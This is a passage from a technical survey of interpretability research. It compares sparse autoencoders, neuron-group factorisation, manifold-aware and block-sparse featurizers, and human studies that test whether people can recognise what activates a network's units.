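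These experiments suit SpaDE better than they suit the superposition hypothesis. Every artificial example belongs to exactly one cluster, whereas an ordinary SAE is meant for features that add together, such as fur and a collar in the same patch. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts. The DINOv2 experiments used SAEs with 200 dictionary entries for a layer of 768 channels, so they didn't test dictionaries larger than the layer. Still, the results are good evidence that an SAE's dictionary can miss a concept that is present in the layer, and that a different kind of SAE might find it.

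### Groups of neurons in language models

Some researchers think it is better to keep polysemantic neurons and find out how they combine. An SAE learns its directions from scratch, and its loss doesn't involve the network's weights. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2026) instead build each feature from a small set of neurons in a language model.

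They use the model's MLP layers. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, an MLP layer computes thousands of neuron activations and adds a weighted sum of them to the residual stream. A neuron in this setting corresponds to a channel in a convolutional layer, and a token corresponds to a position. The matrix A has one row per neuron and one column per token, the reverse of the layout used for images. Semi-non-negative matrix factorisation (semi-NMF) approximates it as

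A ≈ ZY, with Y ≥ 0.

Each column of Z is a group of neurons with their weights. The weights can be negative because MLP activations often are. Y contains the strength of each group at each token, so a researcher can look up which words activate a group.

The algorithm alternates between the two matrices. When Y is fixed, the best Z is given by AYᵀ(YYᵀ)⁻¹, apart from a small term that keeps the inverse stable. When Z is fixed, the algorithm multiplies each entry of Y by the matching entry of

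√( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y) )

where [ ]₊ keeps the positive entries of a matrix, and [ ]₋ keeps the negative ones without their minus signs. Nothing under the root is negative, so Y stays non-negative, as in Lee and Seung's rules for ordinary NMF.

To keep the groups small, the algorithm zeroes all but the largest 1% of weights, by absolute value, in each column of Z. An MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so each group contains about 143. For GPT-2 Small, the limit was 5%, or about 154 of the 3,072 neurons in each layer.

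### Steering with groups and with SAE directions

If a group represents a concept, amplifying it should make the model write about that concept. Shafran and colleagues tested this by asking models to continue the words "I think that" while they amplified one group. They generated eight continuations at each of seven strengths in both the positive and negative directions, or 112 per group. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept, each on a scale from 0 to 2. The main score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the group's best setting.

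They compared 100 groups per layer with three alternatives:

- 100 randomly chosen directions from large published SAEs
- SAEs with 100 entries that they trained themselves on MLP activations
- difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activations for 72 neutral sentences from the average for 72 sentences about the concept

Difference-in-means needs a concept named in advance, so researchers usually expect it to beat methods that must discover concepts themselves. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the semi-NMF groups scored higher than both kinds of SAE at every layer tested, and often matched or beat difference-in-means. The scores for the alternatives appear only in a plot, so the exact size of the lead is hard to state.

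A separate test measured whether groups respond to their concepts. It used all three models, including GPT-2, which was not in the steering test. More than 75% of the groups matched the activations for sentences about their concept better than those for unrelated sentences. The published SAEs did about as well.

The steering result is weaker evidence against large dictionaries than it appears. Shafran and colleagues trained SAEs with far fewer entries than the layer had neurons, and found them hard to train on so little data. The published SAEs were large, but a random sample of their entries may include many obscure ones. The semi-NMF groups came from 200 sentences about 20 chosen concepts, and each method was tested mainly on the concepts it had found. Shafran and colleagues never benchmarked as many as 500 groups, so it is unclear whether semi-NMF would work with thousands.

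### Neurons that related features share

The groups also showed how related features share neurons. In a set of sentences about time, Shafran and colleagues found a group for each day of the week. All seven groups shared a core of neurons, and each had some of its own. The groups for Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with those for the weekdays.

They then amplified these neurons in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in the model's score for each day's name. Amplifying the shared core raised all seven scores by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons unique to one day raised that day's score, by 0.5 for Tuesday up to 4.5 for Thursday, and lowered other days' scores in 40 of 42 cases. The two exceptions involved adjacent days. Thursday's neurons slightly raised Wednesday's score, and Saturday's slightly raised Sunday's.

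This suggests another explanation for feature splitting, where one entry in a small SAE's dictionary corresponds to several entries in a larger SAE's dictionary. For example, the small dictionary might have one entry for days in general, while the larger one has an entry for each day. Shafran and colleagues think the splitting reflects how the model combines its neurons, and isn't necessarily a by-product of SAE training.

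To look for such hierarchies more widely, they factorised the groups themselves into broader "parent" groups. In Llama, amplifying a parent promoted 46% of the words that its child groups promoted most, compared with 5% for unrelated groups. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%. They conclude that the hierarchy comes from the model and not from the factorisation. But the second factorisation chooses the parents to reconstruct their children, so a parent would share some of its children's effects even if the model had no such hierarchy, and the comparison with unrelated groups doesn't correct for this. The weekday experiment is more convincing because it amplified separate sets of neurons and found different effects.

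### From language models to convolutional networks

An activation function acts separately on each MLP neuron, as it does on each convolutional channel. This gives both kinds of layer a privileged basis, so it makes sense in both to build features from a few existing units. Klindt and colleagues provided some direct evidence from vision in their 2023 work on image networks and brain recordings, where they found sparse combinations of neurons that were easier to interpret than the neurons they contained. A combination of 1% of the units would be much smaller in a convolutional layer than in Llama, with only about five channels out of 512.

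Other parts of the result transfer less well to vision. According to Elhage and colleagues, many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 have one clear meaning, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, so single channels are a stronger alternative in vision. The steering test has no exact equivalent for an image classifier, which produces class scores instead of text. The closest test is to remove a group and see which predictions change, as the CoinRun experiment did with buzzsaws.

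The triangle doesn't transfer directly to convolutional layers with a ReLU either, because two of its directions contain negative numbers, which a ReLU layer can't produce. If each feature on its own produces only zero or positive activations, the overlap between two features can't be negative. In the toy model, a ReLU after the two-dimensional layer removes negative overlaps on its own, but removing positive overlaps also requires a threshold. Superposition is still possible in a ReLU layer, but the interference is harder to remove.

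*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits polysemantic channels in vision networks according to what activates them, producing more units than channels while keeping the network's own computation. For the positions where a channel is most active, the method multiplies each activation in the previous layer by its weight to get that activation's exact contribution. It clusters the positions by these contributions and creates one subunit per cluster. It assigns each incoming weight to the subunits whose clusters rely on it most, or divides the weight equally if no cluster clearly dominates.

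Suppose a channel responds to cats and cars, with incoming weights of 2 for whiskers, 3 for wheels and 1 for smooth edges. The cat subunit might receive (2, 0, 0.5) and the car subunit (0, 3, 0.5). These add up to the original weights, so for every image the subunits' values add up to the channel's value before its activation function. DUNE therefore leaves no reconstruction error, unlike SAEs and semi-NMF. But it splits each channel separately, so a feature that the network spreads over five channels would still be divided among at least five subunits.

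## Blocks of directions for concepts that vary continuously

Each unit described so far has one number at each position, which measures how active the unit is there. One number is enough to represent the presence of whiskers, but it may not be enough for properties that vary continuously, such as the orientation of a curve, the angle of the light or the pose of a head.

Suppose a layer represents the orientation θ of a curve as the point (cos θ, sin θ), so the orientations form a circle. The activation along the direction (1, 0) is cos θ, which is 0.5 at both 60 and 300 degrees. It is negative for half of the circle, where the ReLU in an SAE's encoder would set it to zero. The SAE therefore needs several directions. If only one may be active at a time, four evenly spaced directions leave some orientations 45 degrees from the nearest one, and the reconstruction error there is 71% of the point's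 length. With 12 directions the worst error is 26%, and with 36 it is 9%. Anyone inspecting the SAE with 36 directions would find 36 narrow curve detectors and have to work out that they all represent the same variable.

Continuous variation causes this problem when the activations lie along a curve. If a layer instead placed temperatures along a straight line from the origin, the strength of a single direction would give the temperature.

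### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, model the activations at one position as a sum:

a = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₛ

Each term in the sum is a point on a concept manifold, a curved, low-dimensional set of activations along which one concept varies. Only a few of the many concepts contribute to each sum. For a patch of brightly lit fur, one term might give the type of fur and another the brightness. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this model becomes the one behind ordinary SAEs.

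A circle has one degree of freedom, the angle, but spans two dimensions of the activation space. A helix also has one degree of freedom but spans three dimensions. A dictionary needs one direction for each dimension the manifold spans, rather than one for each degree of freedom.

Bhalla and colleagues found such shapes in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, including a circle for the days of the week and a helix for years. When they gradually moved an activation from one typical of Wednesday to one typical of Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does. But they treat the sum of manifolds as a working assumption, and describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and "partly hope".

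### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed set of the SAE's directions can reconstruct every point on the manifold. The set can have no more directions than the number of dimensions the manifold spans, which is two for a circle. Otherwise the SAE tiles the manifold, using different directions for different regions. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. In shattering, each direction covers its own patch and is rarely active at the same time as the others, like the 36 curve detectors. In dilution, several directions are active at every point, and the set changes gradually along the manifold, so each region has more directions than it needs.

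Capture is provably possible if the dictionary contains directions that span the manifold's subspace and no two directions in the dictionary overlap too much. If the subspace has k dimensions, the limit on the cosine similarity between any two directions is 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a helix. The proof uses an idealised encoder that can assign negative strengths. An ordinary SAE's strengths are zero or positive, so two directions can reach only the wedge between them. A circle around the origin therefore needs at least three directions, as in the triangle example, which is too many for capture in the strict sense.

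To see what trained SAEs do, Bhalla and colleagues made artificial data from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and straight segments. Each data point was the sum of points on four of these manifolds, in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 directions and allowed between 3 and 25 to be active at once. For each manifold, they selected as many directions as the manifold had dimensions and measured how much of its variation those directions reconstructed.

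The SAEs captured manifolds best with about four active directions. Unrelated manifolds shared directions when fewer were active, and the SAEs diluted the manifolds when many more were. However, four of these manifolds together take up about ten dimensions on average, so four active directions are too few to reconstruct their sum accurately.

In five kinds of SAE tested on Llama with 64 or more active directions, the reconstruction of each manifold kept improving well after the number of selected directions exceeded the manifold's number of dimensions, which indicates dilution. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some directions that became active for years ending in a particular digit, and others whose activity depended on the decade.

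### Regrouping directions after training

If an SAE has divided a manifold among many directions, a researcher can try to group those directions again. Comparing the directions themselves is unreliable, because two directions that span a circle may be at right angles. Checking which directions are active together is better, but ordinary correlations can also mislead, since two directions may be correlated only because both tend to be active with a third.

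Bhalla and colleagues separate direct from indirect links with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if direction i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ gᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs of directions. The number gᵢ accounts for how often direction i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly i and j tend to be active together once the model has accounted for all the other directions. With only two directions, both g values at zero and a coupling of 0.5, the two are 2.7 times as likely to match (both active or both inactive) as to differ.

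Captured manifolds should produce positive couplings, because the same directions are always active together. Shattered manifolds should produce negative couplings, because an active direction makes its neighbours less likely to be active. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings. Since a strong coupling of either sign suggests a shared manifold, the method searches for clusters of strongly coupled directions, regardless of sign.

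On the artificial data, the clusters matched the known manifolds. In one of the Llama SAEs, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. The case for the Ising model over simpler measures is weaker. When Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine directions from three manifolds, a much simpler one, the probability that one direction is active given that another is, also separated the manifolds cleanly. They call regrouping "a workaround, not a solution", because directions that respond to several things blur the pattern.

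### Why ordinary SAEs keep splitting concepts

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, give two mathematical reasons to doubt that longer training or a larger dictionary would eliminate the splitting.

One concerns the number of directions that may be active at once. Suppose a feature takes up d dimensions and the SAE can use only k directions for it at a time, with k less than d. To reconstruct every point of the feature to within an error ε, the dictionary needs at least

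N ≥ C(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

directions, where t is the length of the feature's activations and C doesn't depend on ε. For a circle with one active direction, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the bound. For a four-dimensional feature with one active direction, the exponent is 3, and halving the error multiplies the bound by eight. Once k reaches d, just d directions are enough for a perfect reconstruction. The bound assumes that the feature fills at least a patch of the sphere in its subspace, so it doesn't cover a thin curve such as a helix.

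The other reason is the penalty on total strength, and it applies even when enough directions may be active. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct the point (0.6, 0.8) with strengths that add up to 1.4. A third direction pointing straight at (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs it equally well with a strength of 1, so the penalty falls from 1.4λ to λ. A direction pointing straight at any other point off the axes also reduces that point's penalty, so extra directions lower the loss even when the reconstruction doesn't need them. Dalili and Mahdavi prove this for features spread evenly over a sphere, assuming a modest penalty and an SAE that finds the best strengths. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, and they note that their result doesn't show that TopK training must split features.

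Their alternative, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), divides the dictionary into groups of directions and keeps only the most active groups. It puts no sparsity penalty on the individual strengths inside a group, but a different penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need.

In GPT-2 Small, they trained a SASA with 4,096 groups of six directions and compared it with three kinds of SAE with the same number of directions. For each of ten families of concepts, such as weekdays or colours, they selected the group that best detected the family and used the strengths of its six directions to predict which member was in the text. The average accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 68.9% for the best ordinary SAE, which used up to six directions per family. SASA preserved slightly less of the language model's performance, 98.7% compared with up to 99.7% for the SAEs.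 Its groups were also a little harder to describe. When another language model predicted a unit's activity from a short description, it scored 83.2% for SASA and 86% to 88% for the SAEs.

### Selecting blocks by their norm

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to vision models. Its block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) rebuild the activations as hD, like an SAE, but divide the dictionary D into blocks of b directions and the strengths h into matching blocks. A BSF uses each block's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared strengths, to select which blocks stay active.

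Suppose three blocks of two directions each have the strengths (3, −4), (4, 0) and (2, 3). Their norms are 5, 4 and about 3.6. If two blocks may be active, the BSF keeps the first two whole and sets the third to zero, even though both strengths in the third are larger than the 0 it keeps in the second.

The three variants differ in how they compute the strengths and select the blocks:

| Variant | Strengths | Active blocks |
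| --- | --- | --- |
| Vanilla | From a separately learned encoder | The k blocks with the largest norms |
| Grassmannian | From the dictionary itself, as γaDᵀ, with the directions in each block at right angles | The k blocks with the largest norms |
| Group Lasso | From a separately learned encoder | All blocks whose norms exceed a learned threshold |

In the Grassmannian variant, γ is a single learned number that corrects the overall scale. The Group Lasso variant also adds a penalty on the norms. It shrinks every active block, multiplying its strengths by 1 − θ/norm, where θ is the block's threshold. With a threshold of 1, the block (3, −4) becomes (2.4, −3.2).

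The norm is a natural choice because it doesn't depend on the axes inside the block. The earlier rotation by 53 degrees turned the coordinates (3, 1) into (2.6, −1.8) without moving the point. The norm is 3.16 in both cases, while the sum of the absolute values rises from 4 to 4.4. A penalty on individual strengths would therefore favour one set of axes over another, although both describe the same subspace. Since training doesn't favour any particular axes within a block, an investigator shouldn't try to name them one by one. The example also shows why BSFs leave out the ReLU, which would cut off most of the subspace and keep only the part where all the strengths are positive.

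To interpret a block, Fel and colleagues read its norm as the strength of the concept, as they would for an SAE direction. They then run principal component analysis on the block's contributions across many images, and colour each image patch by its coordinates on the first three components. In one DINOv3 block, for example, the coordinates ranged from leafy cabbage to cauliflower florets.

They also derive block sparsity from the manifold model. Suppose each concept is present independently with the same small probability, is equally likely to be anywhere within a ball in its own subspace, and combines with random noise. With a fixed dictionary, the most probable explanation of the activations then minimises

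½‖a − hD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks).

Solving this exactly is impractical for a large dictionary, so the three variants approximate it. The derivation assumes a filled ball rather than a curve. A BSF searches for the flat subspace containing a manifold, and the manifold's shape appears only when someone plots the points.

### Recovering known manifolds

Fel and colleagues tested the method on artificial data much like that of Bhalla and colleagues, with 128 manifolds in 128 dimensions. Half the manifolds were straight segments and half were curved shapes, and each data point was the sum of points from four manifolds. For each manifold, they found the block whose activity best predicted its presence and measured R², the share of the manifold's variation that that block reconstructed. The three variants averaged between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 possible with the true subspaces.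 A TopK SAE averaged about 0.53, even though it could use as many directions for each manifold as the manifold had dimensions.

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) retested the Grassmannian variant on similar data. They also helped the SAE by regrouping its directions after training, and added a harder dataset in which some concepts tended to occur together.

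| Average R² | Fel and colleagues | Jerpelea and Ananthram | With correlated concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| SAE | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE with regrouped directions | – | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The advantage over SAEs held up, but the scores were lower. Part of the difference may come from tuning, since Fel and colleagues report each method at its best settings. Regrouping closed much of the gap on the easier dataset, so an SAE's dictionary holds more of the manifold structure than one would infer from its individual directions.

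Jerpelea and Ananthram found that BSFs split manifolds too, usually between two blocks that cover nearly perpendicular parts of the same shape. Changing the number of blocks didn't help, and with eight blocks active at once, every manifold was split. A selection rule that stops overlapping blocks from being active together worked better, raising the share of well-recovered manifolds in the correlated data from 77% to 90%.

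All of these tests favour BSFs, because the data are sums of a few low-dimensional manifolds, as the method assumes. A mixture of factor analysers, which also learns subspaces but assumes that each activation belongs to just one of them, scored 0.38. When Fel and colleagues kept its subspaces but added their contributions together, the score rose to about 0.88, which shows the effect of matching a method's assumptions to the data. The tests show that BSFs can find this structure where it exists, but they don't establish whether real activations have it. Fel and colleagues call the manifold model a hypothesis.

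### Counting the bits

Real activations have no known manifolds to compare the blocks with, and reconstruction accuracy can't determine the right block size because larger blocks always reconstruct better. Fel and colleagues therefore measured description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a fixed accuracy. This total includes the bits that identify the active blocks, give their strengths, and correct the remaining error, plus a small share of the bits needed to send the dictionary once.

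Grouping directions into blocks can greatly reduce the number of bits needed to name the active ones. There are 4,950 ways to choose 2 active blocks out of 100, so naming them takes about 12.3 bits (log₂ 4,950). If each block has three directions, the dictionary has 300 directions, 6 of them active. Naming those 6 separately takes about 39.8 bits, because there are 963 billion combinations. Both schemes must also send six strengths. Blocks are worthwhile only if the directions in a block tend to be needed together, because when a concept uses just one of the three, the other two strengths are wasted.

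The measurements used DINOv3, a successor to the vision transformer DINOv2, which produces 768 activations for each patch of an image. Fel and colleagues set the required accuracy at an R² of 0.8 because degrading the activations to that level hardly affected image classification or segmentation, although estimating depth required about 0.9. They trained 288 featurizers with different block sizes, numbers of blocks and limits on activity. The Grassmannian variant always needed fewer bits than an SAE, and the fewest with blocks of two to four directions.

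The best block size for the vanilla variant was between one and three, so in some settings single directions gave the shortest description. The minima were also shallow, and Fel and colleagues trust the direction of the effect more than any particular block size.

These curves compare featurizers with the same number of units, so a BSF with blocks of three has three times as many directions as the SAE it is compared with. Naming the active units takes the same amount of information for both, so the BSF's advantage must come from a smaller remaining error, not from needing less information to name the units, as in the example above. Comparing dictionaries with equal numbers of directions would better test whether grouping directions helps.

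A separate analysis measured how many of its dimensions a block uses. Stable rank is 1 if all of a block's variation lies along one axis, and 16 if it is spread evenly over 16 axes. Even in blocks of 16, the average stable rank levelled off at around 3, and Fel and colleagues conclude that DINOv3's concepts are typically two- to four-dimensional. But stable rank depends mostly on the strongest axes, so a value of 3 indicates roughly how many axes dominate a block. The same study also measured effective rank, which gives weaker axes more weight, and found that vanilla and Grassmannian blocks of 16 used about ten dimensions.

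### Classes, light and shadow in DINOv3

If blocks match concepts better than single directions, they should be better at detecting object classes. For each ImageNet class, Fel and colleagues looked for the block that detected it best, measured by F1 score. Blocks did better than SAE directions at every limit on the number of active units, and their lead grew with block size.

This comparison also favours blocks, because the researchers used the class labels to find the direction within each block that best separated the class from the others. An SAE unit has only one direction, so it can't be adjusted in this way. Larger blocks have more directions to choose from, so their scores would probably rise somewhat even if they corresponded to concepts no better.

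Blocks also produced smoother maps than single directions did. With 64 active units, the maps for blocks of four varied about a fifth as much between neighbouring patches. One would expect this if a block stays active while a concept changes gradually across an image.

For the lighting experiment, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models, including a bunny, a cow and a teapot, with the sun at different positions and heights, so the true lighting was known. They then ranked the blocks by how closely their contributions followed the lighting across all the models. Of the two blocks that stood out, one followed how much sunlight reached the object and the other followed the amount of cast shadow. Both were active for every model, so they weren't responding to a particular shape. The norm of the sunlight block followed the true brightness at every height of the sun.

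This is good evidence that DINOv3 represents lighting separately from objects. It is weaker evidence that lighting needs a block, because the norm is a single number, and a single direction might also have followed the brightness. Fel and colleagues expect an SAE to divide lighting among many directions, one for each region and intensity, but the renderings don't test this.

One experiment used SDXL, a model that generates images, to test whether moving within a block affects what a network does. When SDXL was prompted for a pretzel, setting one block to different points that real activations had reached changed the pretzel's shape. In a separate BSF, trained on InceptionV1, a single block covered curves of every orientation.

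### Fixed block sizes and scattered concepts

All blocks in a BSF have the same size, which has to be chosen before training, although a straight segment needs one direction and a sphere needs three. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that some blocks of three directions had merged as many as three unrelated one-dimensional features. They tried to train a BSF with mixed block sizes, but it failed under every selection rule they tested. Larger blocks tend to have larger norms, so they were selected too often, and correcting for size favored the smallest blocks instead. A good assignment of features to mixed-size blocks would have had a lower loss than equal-sized blocks, but training never reached it.

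They also trained BSFs on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Most features were spread over several blocks, and the researchers had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect on a chosen set of features.

Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, tried to gather each concept into one block by using labelled objects during training. Their method initializes some blocks from the activations of labelled objects, then rewards a block for reconstructing what distinguishes its object from the background and for being active in the right place. They trained DINOv3 featurizers with 75 blocks and used a language model to judge whether pairs of image regions that strongly activated the same block had something specific in common, such as an object type, part or material. By this measure, 93.4% of the pairs did, compared with 67.9% for a vanilla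 BSF trained with the same rewards but without the initialization or the automatic balancing of the rewards.

The improvement also held for kinds of object whose labels the method had not used. One block per category detected 66.1% of the image crops containing such an object, compared with 59.2% for the vanilla BSF, at a similar rate of false alarms. Using labels therefore produced some organisation that block sparsity alone had not.

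Block sparsity may also suit some networks better than others. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun think it is unlikely to be the right assumption everywhere, and *Structuring Sparsity* suggests that language and video will need something else. But Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 results are a reason to keep trying blocks for language.

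## Which units people can recognise

Most of the evidence for SAE directions and blocks comes from reconstruction errors, class labels and artificial data, which don't show whether a person can see what the images that activate a unit have in common. Researchers have measured this with human participants, mostly using one simple test.

### Choosing between two photographs

In each trial, a participant sees nine photographs that strongly activate a unit and nine that hardly activate it. Two new photographs appear between the sets, one that activates the unit strongly and one that doesn't. The participant has to pick the one that belongs with the strongly activating set. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

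*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test to find out whether the synthetic images made by feature visualisation help people understand a network. The units were whole channels of InceptionV1. Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time when the examples were synthetic images and 92% of the time when they were photographs. Without examples, they were close to chance. A second experiment with 23 participants found no significant difference between people who knew about convolutional networks and people who didn't.

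These scores are close to an upper limit, because Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the test easy by taking the new photographs from the extremes of each channel's range. They also admit that they were often surprised by participants' correct answers and couldn't explain how participants had reached them.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the test to 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Participants scored about 80% for every network when the examples were photographs. Some networks had 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet or 400 times as much training data, but none was easier to interpret.

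For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues made the test slightly harder by taking the new photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. People can therefore often recognise what activates a unit most, but this tells them much less about its weaker activations.

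All of these experiments tested the network's own units and explicitly assumed that each feature has its own unit. A score of 80% is well above chance, but it doesn't show whether people would do better with other directions in activation space.

### Channels compared with NMF directions

Colin and colleagues used the test to compare channels with directions found by NMF. They recruited 481 people online for three experiments, and 392 completed them successfully. Each participant saw only channels or only directions, in 40 trials that each used a different unit.

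For ResNet50, the study started from 80 units that Zimmermann and colleagues had tested, spread over 43 layers. For units from convolutional layers, it used the matching channels after batch normalisation and the ReLU, because NMF needs non-negative activations. For VGG16, it used 80 channels picked at random from 11 layers.

Colin and colleagues matched each channel with a direction. They took the 300 images that activated the channel most and used CRAFT to factorise the whole layer's activations for those images into ten directions. They then kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

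| Experiment | NMF directions | Channels | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 83.5% | 78.8% | 4.7 |
| ResNet50, controlled for semantic category | 85.1% | 76.2% | 8.9 |
| VGG16, controlled for semantic category | 81.5% | 77.1% | 4.4 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend about 1.5 points either side of each score, and the difference is statistically significant in all three experiments. Guessing is right half the time, so the gap in recognition is larger than the gap in scores. If participants guessed whenever they didn't recognise the pattern, a score of 85.1% would mean they recognised it in 70% of trials, and 76.2% would mean 52%.

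The experiments show a moderate advantage for directions. People did well with channels too, so the results don't support the view that single channels are meaningless.

### Reaching the answer by elimination

A participant can sometimes choose correctly without knowing what the unit responds to. In one of Colin and colleagues' trials, the weakly activating photographs showed that the channel was not a monkey detector, so anyone could rule out one of the two new photographs. It was much harder to say what the strongly activating photographs had in common.

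The second and third experiments controlled for this. Colin and colleagues looked up the ImageNet labels of the strongly activating photographs and searched for weakly activating photographs with the same labels. If there weren't enough, they moved up WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, to a broader category, for example from a breed of dog to dogs in general. This worked for all but one unit, which they excluded.

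With the control, the score for ResNet50's channels fell from 78.8% to 76.2%, while that for its directions rose from 83.5% to 85.1%. Removing a shortcut should not make a test easier, so the rise is probably chance variation between two sets of participants. But the results give no sign that the directions scored higher because of semantic category. Colin and colleagues looked through the trials by hand and concluded that the control had only partly solved the problem.

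*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) later measured how well people can do by elimination. The experiment replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit, so participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

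Differences in this baseline can reverse a comparison between models. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. But ResNet-50 was 23 points above its measured elimination baseline, while ViT-B/32 was about 26 points above its own.

The same problem could affect the comparison between channels and directions. The baseline experiment used the networks' own units, so nobody knows whether elimination works equally well for NMF directions. If it works better for them, some of their lead over channels comes from elimination rather than from recognising a pattern. The category control makes this less likely, because it removes the most obvious way to eliminate an answer.

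### Deeper layers and different networks

Participants found the directions easier to recognise in deeper layers. The correlation between a direction's score and the depth of its layer was 0.35 for ResNet50 and 0.38 for VGG16. For channels, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of directions over channels grows with depth.

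The evidence that the advantage of directions over channels grows with depth is weaker than the evidence for the advantage itself. The correlation with depth is significant for directions (0.38) and not for channels (0.24), but that doesn't establish that the two correlations differ. With about 80 units of each kind, a standard test that treats the two samples as independent shows no significant difference between the correlations. Testing whether the gap within each matched pair grows with depth would settle the question.

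The choice of unit also changed which network looked easier to interpret. With channels, VGG16 scored 77.1% and ResNet50 76.2%, which is not a significant difference. With directions, ResNet50 scored higher, at 85.1% against 81.5%. Colin and colleagues give a p-value of 0.016 for this difference, which is the one-sided value. A two-sided test would give 0.032.

Earlier rankings of networks had used only the networks' own units. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) describe an automated version of the test whose predictions correlate well with human results. Colin and colleagues note that VGG16 scored higher than ResNet50 on this measure, at 89.3% against 87.4%.

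Colin and colleagues suspect that superposition hides how interpretable ResNet50 is. To test this, they measured how close each NMF direction came to a single channel. For a direction with p weights, the score is

(√p − s) / (√p − 1),

where s is the sum of the weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. With four channels, the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, so ResNet50's directions were spread over more channels.

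The difference is significant but small. In a layer of 512 channels, a direction weighted equally across 195 channels would score 0.40, and one weighted equally across 166 would score 0.45. By this measure, the directions in both networks are spread over many channels. Superposition is different from spreading a feature over several channels, so the score measures it only indirectly. In another version of their abstract, Colin and colleagues describe ResNet50's representations more cautiously, as "more distributed and potentially more superposed".

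### Whether the recognisable units affect the output

Directions that people recognise would be of little use if they didn't affect the network's output. Colin and colleagues therefore used activation-times-gradient attribution to estimate how much each unit contributed to the class score on its 300 most activating images. They found no significant difference between the directions and their matching channels in ResNet50, but the directions contributed slightly more in VGG16.

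This result rules out the simple objection that NMF had found attractive patterns that don't affect the network's predictions. But it is still an estimate from gradients, because the researchers didn't remove the units and measure how the predictions changed, as those who studied the CoinRun network did with the buzzsaw group.

### One direction out of ten

The way Colin and colleagues chose the directions gives the directions an advantage over channels. Suppose a channel's top 300 images are 180 dog heads and 120 car fronts. NMF might put the dog heads in one direction and the car fronts in another. The dog-head direction would be chosen because it is the strongest in more images. Participants shown that direction would then see only dog heads, while those shown the channel would see a mixture of dogs and cars.

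The comparison is then between a mixed set of images and its largest consistent part. Any reasonable way of splitting the mixture would probably produce a more uniform set. The experiment supports the claim that many channels mix separable patterns and that people notice the improvement when these are separated, but it provides less evidence about NMF in particular.

Colin and colleagues rejected choosing one of the ten directions at random because some might contain only noise, which would be unfair to NMF. They also rejected choosing the direction with the most influence on the output, because they hadn't selected the channels by influence. Their rule is a sensible compromise, but it leaves out the other nine directions. In the example, a researcher who wanted to explain the channel would also have to recognise the car fronts.

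The choice of images is another limitation. For each channel, Colin and colleagues selected the 2,500 images that activated it most and the 400 that activated it least from the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. They then ranked these 2,900 images by how strongly they activated the matching direction. If something in the other 47,100 images also activated the dog-head direction, participants wouldn't have seen it.

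The paper also acknowledges that its experiments didn't include a dictionary fitted to a whole layer. Researchers normally use SAEs this way, and it is harder than fitting ten directions to images that one channel has already selected. A whole-layer dictionary must find directions that work across all images, and may include many that nobody can recognise.

### Pointing and naming

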